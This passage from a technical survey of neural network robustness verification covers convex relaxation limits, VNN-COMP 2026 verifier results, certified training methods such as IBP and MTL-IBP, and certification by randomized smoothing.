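Optimising the lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. For a single unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the tightest convex description is the triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that many of the fast methods of the time were approximations to one linear program built from such triangles. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that program exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and measure how much looser the approximations were.

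Even the exact solution left most of the gap between the proved bounds and the best attacks, so faster or cleverer optimisation within this family of methods could not close it. This limit is the barrier in the paper's title.

The small network runs into the same barrier. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs have an input of 1, and the triangles allow each an output of up to 1.5. This allows a margin of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so no method that describes each ReLU separately can prove a better bound than −0.5. The two outputs never add up to more than 2, but the separate triangles don't include this limit. Adding the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 gives m ≥ 0.5 without splitting.

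Constraints of this kind are called multi-neuron relaxations. Tools such as kPoly (2019) and PRIMA (2022) compute them for small groups of ReLUs. These relaxations can be much tighter than triangles, but a large network has an enormous number of possible groups, and describing even one group exactly becomes computationally demanding as the group grows. Splitting gets past the barrier by fixing the states of ReLUs. A ReLU whose state is fixed is a linear function and needs no triangle, but the number of cases grows as more ReLUs are split.

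In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks that exploit this weakness. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs are the same number s plus different constants, as in ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s). This difference is never negative, but if s ranges from −2 to 2, the best lower bound a verifier can get by treating the ReLUs separately is −0.75. A network that sums many such pairs can be easy to prove robust by hand but very hard for a verifier to certify.

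Another of their constructions uses concave margins, which curve downwards like a dome. A concave function on a box is always lowest at a corner. The small network's margins are also concave, so checking four corners would have been enough to verify it, but general-purpose verifiers don't look for such shortcuts.

Some verifiers combine splitting with *cutting planes*, which are inequalities that remove points from the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. An example is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each cut its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits, which keeps the computation on the graphics processor.

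Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a method called BICCOS that derives cuts from branches the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the case in which ReLU 1 is on and ReLU 3 is off. If a₁ and a₃ are the mixed-integer program's 0-or-1 switches for these ReLUs, with 1 meaning on, the inequality a₁ − a₃ ≤ 0 rules out exactly that combination. The verifier can use this cut in all its other branches, even if it has not split on either ReLU there.

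α,β-CROWN combines all of these CROWN methods in one program. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers then added a way to discard parts of a branch that are already proved and tighten the bounds on what remains. They reported that this cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

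### Thirteen tools on equal-cost machines

The annual competition is the best available comparison of these tools. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 of them on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three machines, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processor cores instead. Ten teams chose a machine with a graphics processor. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 tasks, or instances.

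At 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. Speed earns nothing as long as the tool finishes in time. These are the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
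|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
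| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the instances and Vibecheck 92 per cent. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances in the smaller extended track, 154 of them by finding a counterexample.

Vibecheck's performance was surprising because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whereas α,β-CROWN rests on years of published research. Vibecheck had or shared the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and lost no points for wrong answers. More than half of its deficit against α,β-CROWN came from one benchmark of traffic-sign networks, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

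Vibecheck mostly uses known methods, including optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming. Its developers call only its branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". The result is therefore strong evidence that an AI agent directed by experts can now turn the field's literature into a competitive tool in weeks, but weaker evidence that the agent found better ways to verify networks. Bak had also written nnenum, an established verifier, so he knew the subject very well.

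Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops there without any splitting. It still solved 1,551 instances, or 46 per cent.

SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. A plain attack finds most of the counterexamples that anyone can find, and more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs. This fits the view of Troxell and colleagues that robust but difficult instances are the informative ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a graphics processor and because several benchmarks contain few or no instances that basic CROWN can prove.

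### What the scores leave out

A tool's total score depends on both how well it works and how many kinds of network it accepts. Bright, from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV but ranked two places lower, because it supports only simple architectures and took part in 11 benchmarks, while NNV took part in 19. Bright's results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs, were close to NeuralSAT's.

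The instance counts also give some benchmarks more weight than others. The safeNLP benchmark alone supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Its networks have only about 4,000 parameters and classify sentences that a language model has already turned into 30 numbers. NeuralSAT solved 963 of these instances, but penalties for wrong answers on the others reduced its safeNLP score to zero, and it lost third place overall as a result.

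Because of the rescaling, each score also depends on the other entrants' results. On the benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers that, like language models, are built from attention layers), ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, so α,β-CROWN, which proved 123, got 61.5 points instead of 100.

Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's 200 claims, but the benchmark's designers had removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT proved only 35 CIFAR-100 instances, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. Its perfect result on the transformers deserves some doubt until somebody checks it independently. Leaving it out would not change the order of the top two.

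The competition is not fully independent of its entrants. Several organisers entered their own tools, entrants vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. The organisers publish the benchmarks, scripts and results, so outsiders can repeat the runs. Vibecheck did nearly as well as α,β-CROWN on most of those seven, so those benchmarks probably don't explain the winner's lead over the other entrants.

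### How instances become hard or easy

The people who propose a benchmark select its instances, so the percentage a verifier solves does not estimate how often it would succeed on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that basic CROWN could already verify. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18 per cent of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch unsound tools. For the transformers, they removed both the images that were easy to verify and those on which their attack worked. Kaulen chose some of the instances for a benchmark of certifiably trained networks from those on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

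Proposers also set the time limits, which normally total at most six hours per benchmark. A safeNLP instance gets 20 seconds, a CIFAR-100 instance gets 100 seconds, and an instance for VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, gets an average of 20 minutes. An instance is called unsolved if it was not solved within its time limit on the machine used.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Those instances range from changing one pixel to changing the whole image, and changing one pixel leaves most ReLUs in the same state. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of their 200 instances at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255.

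Part of that difference comes from the filtering and part from the architecture. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through a softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Straight lines fit these operations much less well than they fit a ReLU. A standard vision transformer, ViT-Base, has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these models.

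Troxell and colleagues have an extreme example of why size can mislead. If an input x stays between p and q, then

t + ReLU(p − x) + ReLU(x − q)

equals t throughout, because both ReLUs are always off. If every input first passes through such a unit, the rest of the network receives constants and its output can't change anywhere in the perturbation set. The network is then robust however large the rest of it is, provided that it classifies those constants correctly.

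Difficulty can also be added to a network without changing what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote ReLUSplitter to make old benchmark problems hard again. It takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network in which formerly stable ReLUs have become unstable. One identity that has this effect is

ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + ReLU(−z) + t

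which holds for every z when t is positive. If z always lies between 1 and 3, the original ReLU is always on and needs no approximation. With t = 2, the first two ReLUs on the right can each be on or off. Bounding them separately puts the result anywhere between z − 0.5 and z + 0.5, when the right answer is exactly z. Repeated over many ReLUs, this can turn an easy proof into a long search.

The 2026 benchmark applies ReLUSplitter to older problems, including the ACAS Xu networks, and allows three times the original time limit for the altered versions. Of the 120 instances, SuperSimple solved 52, NeuralSAT solved 108, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all of them. ReLUSplitter makes problems harder, but no longer hard enough to separate the best tools.

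### Progress since 2025

Current verifiers are much faster than the first solvers. Reluplex took 110 hours to check one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks. In 2026, PyRAT proved the same property for all 45 networks in less than three seconds per network.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, improved only slightly between 2025 and 2026. All 16 benchmarks from the 2025 regular track returned in 2026, some with small changes. On these, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95.4 per cent) in 2025 and 2,615 of 2,709 (96.5 per cent) in 2026. Most of the gain came from CIFAR-100, where it solved 160 of 200 instances, up from 129. Many benchmarks draw new instances each year, so a difference of a few instances means little.

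The figures have little room to rise, because α,β-CROWN now solves every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved in 2026, 190 belong to five image-classification benchmarks. A few more benchmarks like those five would test the state of the art better than another set that several tools solve completely.

The other returning tools had mixed results. On the same 16 benchmarks, NNV rose from 1,101 solved instances to 1,903, and PyRAT rose from 2,092 to 2,385, probably helped by its team's switch to a machine with a graphics processor. But NeuralSAT fell from 2,437 to 2,319 and CORA from 1,872 to 1,776, and nnenum and SobolBox also solved fewer than the year before. Vibecheck, a newcomer, finished 65 points behind the leader out of a possible 2,400. That was closer than the 2025 runner-up, NeuralSAT, which finished 137 points behind α,β-CROWN out of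 a possible 1,600.

The number of competing tools has also grown. Brix and colleagues counted eight tools and 12 regular benchmarks in 2024. α,β-CROWN won that year too, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came third. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025, and 13 took part in 2026.

The vision transformers were already in the extended track in 2025, when α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 instances, two more than in 2026.

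## Training networks so that they can be certified

Most of the large networks that verifiers handle well were trained to be verifiable. Ordinary training almost never produces such a network. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained a small convolutional MNIST network in the usual way and tried to certify it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The network misclassified 1.07 per cent of unaltered test digits, but their method could not certify any of the test digits at that radius. The largest radius they could certify was typically about 0.007, a change of less than two grey levels per pixel.

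Such a network mostly isn't robust, since a gradient attack raised its error to 81.68 per cent. The bounds were also too loose to prove anything about the digits that survived the attack. Training on adversarial examples makes a network robust but leaves the bounds too loose. One MNIST network that Melis and colleagues trained this way withstood AutoAttack on 98.97 per cent of test digits at the same limit, yet their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the ten digits it tried. Tjeng and colleagues did verify adversarially trained MNIST networks, but much smaller ones.

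### Two bounds on the worst case

Adversarial training and certified training share a goal, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues stated in 2017. It is to find the weights that minimise, on average over the training images, the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

minimise the average of max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y)

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so each approach puts something easier in its place:

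attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

Adversarial training attacks the current network at every step and trains on the images the attack finds, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. It bounds each class's score over the whole perturbation set, then computes the loss using the lower bound for the right class and the upper bound for every other class.

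A lower bound can be small even when the worst case is bad. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a handwritten 8 on which a gradient attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same perturbation limit that the network classified as a 2.

An upper bound on the loss avoids this problem. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the right class. If the verified loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then p exceeds one half even for the pessimistic list of scores. The right class therefore has the highest score everywhere in the set, so the training loss itself certifies that image. But if the bound is loose, lowering it may require making the network less accurate.

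### Training against a linear program

Wong and Kolter took their upper bound from the triangle relaxation of the ReLU, which turns the search for the lowest margin into a linear program. Solving one for every image and every wrong class at every training step would take far too long, so they used duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem, and the value of any permitted solution to the dual is a lower bound on the original minimum, even if that solution isn't the best one.

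The dual problem has almost the same form as backpropagation, with one free number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), where l and u bound the ReLU's input, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. A single modified backward pass then gives a guaranteed bound, which an ordinary optimiser can reduce by changing the weights.

These are the error rates they report. The last column is the share of test images without a certificate.

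| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Training | Unaltered images | Gradient attack | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

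On MNIST, the gap between the error an attack caused and the proven upper bound on error shrank from 18 percentage points to less than two. The error on unaltered images rose modestly there but more than doubled on the clothing pictures. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training, because the bounds need a separate pass for every input pixel and every unstable ReLU.

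### Interval bounds as a training loss

Gowal and colleagues replaced the linear program with interval arithmetic, the crudest method available. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one run through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval arithmetic, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster successor to Wong and Kolter's method.

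Their loss is

L = κ · loss(z, y) + (1 − κ) · loss(ẑ, y)

where z is the list of scores for the unaltered image and ẑ is the pessimistic list that the intervals give. Minimising this from the start doesn't work well, because the intervals of an untrained network are enormous. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowered κ to ½ and raised ε to its target. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary. Training with a larger ε than the one used in testing often helped too.

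This method, interval bound propagation (IBP), raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.78 to 32.04 per cent. On MNIST at 0.3, it cut the share of digits without a certificate from 19.32 to 8.05 per cent.

The networks had adapted to the interval method. For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.56 per cent of the test images, and a mixed-integer solver with ten minutes per image certified only half a percentage point more. At 2/255, the solver certified about six points more.

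The small network from the previous section shows how such an adaptation can work. Its margin was 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5, but intervals give −1.5. The margin 2.5 − 2 · ReLU(x₁) also has a true minimum of 0.5, and intervals give exactly that value because no two ReLUs share an input. The two functions agree wherever |x₁| ≥ |x₂|. Certified training favours the second, which is easier to bound but does not depend on x₂ at all. If x₂ matters for telling cats from dogs, the network will make more mistakes.

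### Why do looser bounds train better?

A tighter upper bound usually does not make a better training target, contrary to what one would expect, and the field calls this the paradox of certified training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) argues that two other properties matter besides tightness, namely continuity and sensitivity.

Continuity means that the bound does not jump when the weights change slightly. Take a ReLU whose output adds to the margin and whose input ranges from −2 to u. Under CROWN's rule, the slope of its lower line switches from 0 to 1 as u passes 2, so the lower bound on the ReLU is 0 when u = 1.99 and −2 when u = 2.01. A tiny change in one weight can therefore move the bound by 2, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

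Wong and Kolter's slope, u/(u − l), changes smoothly, so jumps can't explain why training with their bound also works less well than training with intervals. Sensitivity, which is how strongly a bound reacts to small changes in the weights, offers an explanation. In a linear bound, the slopes in each layer depend on the bounds of all earlier layers, and these slopes multiply on the way back to the input. This makes the bound a complicated function of the weights that is hard to minimise in small steps. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* also reports that attempts to repair existing relaxations often improved one property but made another worse.

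Melis and colleagues cite a complementary finding by Yuhao Mao and colleagues that training with intervals tightens a network's interval bounds, as in the example above, while training with other bounds does not.

The paradox weakens at small radii. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the final margin. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned CROWN-IBP carefully on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, it reached 76.33 per cent ordinary and 60.94 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 69.18 and 55.99 per cent for plain intervals. At 8/255 the advantage disappeared, and the best certified results required switching almost entirely to intervals by the end of training. This fits an optimisation-based explanation, since a larger radius leaves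 more ReLUs unstable and so more slopes that can jump or compound.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

If the attack loss is too low and the interval loss is too high, a value between them may be closer to the true worst-case loss. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 use this idea.

SABR, by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues, computes intervals over a small box instead of the whole perturbation set. It runs an attack, then places this box, with radius τε, around the point found, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the set. With τ = 1 the box is the full set, and as τ approaches 0 the method becomes adversarial training.

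MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, simply takes a weighted average:

L = α · interval loss + (1 − α) · attack loss

Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, but this doesn't invalidate the certificate, which comes from running a verifier on the finished network. The loss only has to guide training toward a network that the verifier can verify.

Useful values of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a closely related loss on the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset. As α fell, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed. A strong interval term had therefore lowered certified accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy.

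### Certified accuracy in 2026

The verification competition now has a benchmark built from networks of this kind. Its proposer trained six with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for the three networks of standard width, all of which are convolutional with seven layers. The second column gives early results from interval training, by Gowal and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2021) for TinyImageNet. The last column gives the AutoAttack accuracy of Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, which have the same type of architecture.

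| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Early certified | 2026 ordinary | 2026 certified | 2026 timed out | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 33.16% |

Progress at 2/255 has been large: 16 points in eight years. At 8/255 it has been three and a half.

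The best empirical figure at 8/255 is higher, at 75.28 per cent on RobustBench. The verifier accounts for very little of that 40-point gap, because the 2026 network's true robust accuracy would be at most 36.83 per cent even if every image that timed out were robust. A further five points or so separate it from the adversarially trained network of similar design. The remaining 33 points separate that network from the RobustBench leader, and both of their figures were measured with attacks. The leaders on RobustBench are generally much larger and train on extra images. Certified training has trouble with networks that large, because the error of interval bounds grows with depth.

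At 2/255 the results depend more on the verifier. The network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62 per cent, the same as the adversarially trained network's. A wider version has a certified accuracy of only 60.28 per cent, but the verifier timed out on 14.33 per cent of its images, so it may be the more robust of the two.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts reached the 1,000-second limit, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. Most of that computing may be unnecessary for comparing training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the ranking of the best settings stayed the same, and the time to verify their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

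The choice of verifier can also affect how much robustness is certified. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) describe an MNIST network for which attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 48 per cent. One computationally intensive verifier certified 22 per cent. Running a less intensive one first raised this to 36 per cent, partly because the intensive one had failed to converge on some digits.

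### Better methods or better tuning?

Certified training has many settings, such as α, the training ε and the length of each phase, and researchers used to choose them by hand. CTBench, which Mao and colleagues published in 2025, put the main methods into one library and tuned each by grid search. Kaulen and colleagues went further. They argued that a single pair of accuracies is a poor summary, since any method can trade one for the other, and had an optimiser look for each method's whole range of best trade-offs in 300 training runs per benchmark. These are selected CIFAR-10 results:

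| Method and tuning | 2/255, ordinary | 2/255, certified | 8/255, ordinary | 8/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 71.40% | 55.54% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer method is clearly better regardless of tuning. At 8/255, plain intervals match its certified accuracy, and better tuning reduces the newer method's lead in ordinary accuracy from almost six points to less than two. Part of the improvement came from restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss, which Gowal and colleagues had used but later researchers had dropped.

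Published figures are probably too high as well. Researchers commonly tune on the same test images they report results for. Kaulen and colleagues did so for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, but a certified accuracy tuned on the test set is still an optimistic estimate for new images. The certificates for individual test images remain valid.

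The newest methods add a teacher. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, first trains a network on adversarial examples, then trains a second one of the same architecture with the loss

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher at x, student at x′) + α · interval loss

Here x′ is an adversarial version of x, and KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Training on ordinary labels pushes the student's confidence up without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for these gaps. For example, if the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the ideal gap between the student's scores for the two classes is ln 8, or about 2.1.

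This works only if the student is trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and trained a student to match its teacher on clean images only, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 42.48 per cent to 0.52 per cent.

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 65.08 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84 at 8/255 and 28.19 on TinyImageNet. On average, that is 0.37 points above the best earlier ReLU results in the AD-CERT paper's comparison. Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to half a point when they repeated the same training with different random seeds, so the gain is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Their tuned MTL-IBP networks also reached 30.67 per cent on TinyImageNet without a teacher.

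### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

The certified network at 8/255 classifies 57.19 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well over 90 per cent for good ordinary networks. That accuracy would be too low for most uses.

Some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that some faint patterns help on average but don't survive a perturbation. If so, a robust network must do without them. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, even though it doesn't use bounds, so the bounds used in certified training may not be the only cause of the loss.

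But robustness alone can't explain a loss this large. At 8/255, the ordinary accuracy of AD-CERT's certified student is almost 20 points below that of its adversarially trained teacher, and the student also does worse under attack. The RobustBench leader classifies more images correctly under attack than that teacher does on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues reported a larger gap in 2018, on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels with a limit of 1/255. Ordinary training gave 51.16 per cent accuracy, adversarial training 48.48 and interval training 15.96. Unless the adversarially trained networks have weaknesses that no attack has found, most of the lost accuracy comes from making robustness easy to prove.

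SortNet, a different kind of network by Bohang Zhang and colleagues, supports this view. Its design limits how far its output can move, so it doesn't depend on training to tighten its bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its ordinary accuracy is 54.84 per cent, close to that of the ReLU networks, and its certified accuracy is 40.39 per cent, almost five points above the 2026 benchmark network. At 2/255 it does much worse than the ReLU networks, with an ordinary accuracy of 67.72 per cent and a certified accuracy of 56.94 per cent.

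## Certificates at ImageNet scale

Interval training struggled even on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Full-size ImageNet images have 150,528 values each and fall into 1,000 classes. Two methods produce certificates at that scale, and neither tracks individual ReLUs. *Randomized smoothing* takes a majority vote of the network's answers on many noisy copies of an image. The other method builds a network whose Lipschitz constant is small by construction.

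### Noise borrowed from data privacy

The first certificates for a large ImageNet classifier came from differential privacy. This technique protects the people in a database by adding random noise to anything computed from it, so that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any result. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. They added noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, and averaged the network's scores over many draws of the noise.

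With suitably scaled noise, any two images x and x′ within the permitted distance satisfy

P(output for x is in S) ≤ k · P(output for x′ is in S) + δ

for every set of outputs S, where k is a constant above 1 and δ is small. Average scores between 0 and 1 obey the same inequality. An attacker can therefore divide the top class's average score by about k and multiply any other by about k, but can do no more than that. The prediction is safe if

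top average > k² · (highest other average) + (1 + k)δ

With k = 1.5 and δ = 0.01, for example, averages of 0.6 and 0.2 pass the test, because the right-hand side is 0.475.

This argument doesn't depend on what the network does after the noise is added, so it applies to any architecture. Lecuyer and colleagues used it on Google's Inception network, but the bound was loose, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was 16 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Bai Li and colleagues soon proved a better bound, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the best possible bound for Gaussian noise.

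### How far the majority holds

Any classifier f, called the base classifier, can be turned into a *smoothed classifier* g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

Suppose that f answers A with probability at least p_A, and gives every other class with probability at most p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g answers A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

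R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and p_A is at least 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16.

To see why, imagine designing the base classifier whose vote would flip soonest. Around x, it must assign class A to a region that contains 99 per cent of the noisy copies. An attacker then moves the centre of the noise from x to x + r, which makes points further in the direction of r more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. The ratio of the new probability density to the old depends only on how far a point lies along r. Class A keeps the fewest votes after the move if its region consists of the points with the lowest ratios.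 These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to r, which form a half-space. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, makes this argument precise.

In this worst case, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from x, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the image 1.0 towards the boundary, the centre is still 0.16 short of it, and A keeps about 63 per cent of the votes. The vote is tied only when the centre reaches the boundary. Any other base classifier with the same p_A gives A at least as many votes after the move.

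With more than two classes, the designer also gives the strongest rival, B, a half-space at the opposite end. A move of length r lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises B's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Setting the two shares equal and solving for r gives the formula for R.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be arbitrarily large. Related methods exist for language models. The radius can't be improved without extra information, because for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B, the smoothed prediction changes just beyond R. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and R is the exact distance to its boundary. Networks have curved boundaries, so their smoothed versions may be robust well beyond the certified radius.

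The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it moves an ImageNet photograph by about 194 in ℓ2 distance, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. The base classifier has to recognise photographs with that much noise added, or p_A will be too low to certify anything.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

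1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count, using a method that sets the bound too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because chance may have inflated the winning class's share of the first vote. A needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to get a lower bound of 0.99.

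Step 4 sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the other votes went to a single rival. This is simpler, but it can give a smaller radius than the full formula. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and no rival above 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.62 and the simplified one gives 0.42. The procedure also abstains when A has 45 per cent of the votes, even if no rival has more than 10 per cent.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If the true probability were p, n unanimous votes would occur with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives α^(1/n), the highest lower bound on p that unanimous votes can support. For 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, no image can get a certified radius above about 1.9, even if the base classifier gives the same answer for every possible input. Raising the limit to 2.0 would take about 218,000 votes,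 and raising it to 2.5 would take 24 million. More noise also raises the limit, but it makes the images harder to classify.

The error rate α limits the probability that the random draw of the noise produces an incorrect lower bound on p_A, not the share of attacks that succeed. The bound is correct with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, and when it is, the certificate covers every change within the radius. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the ceiling on the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

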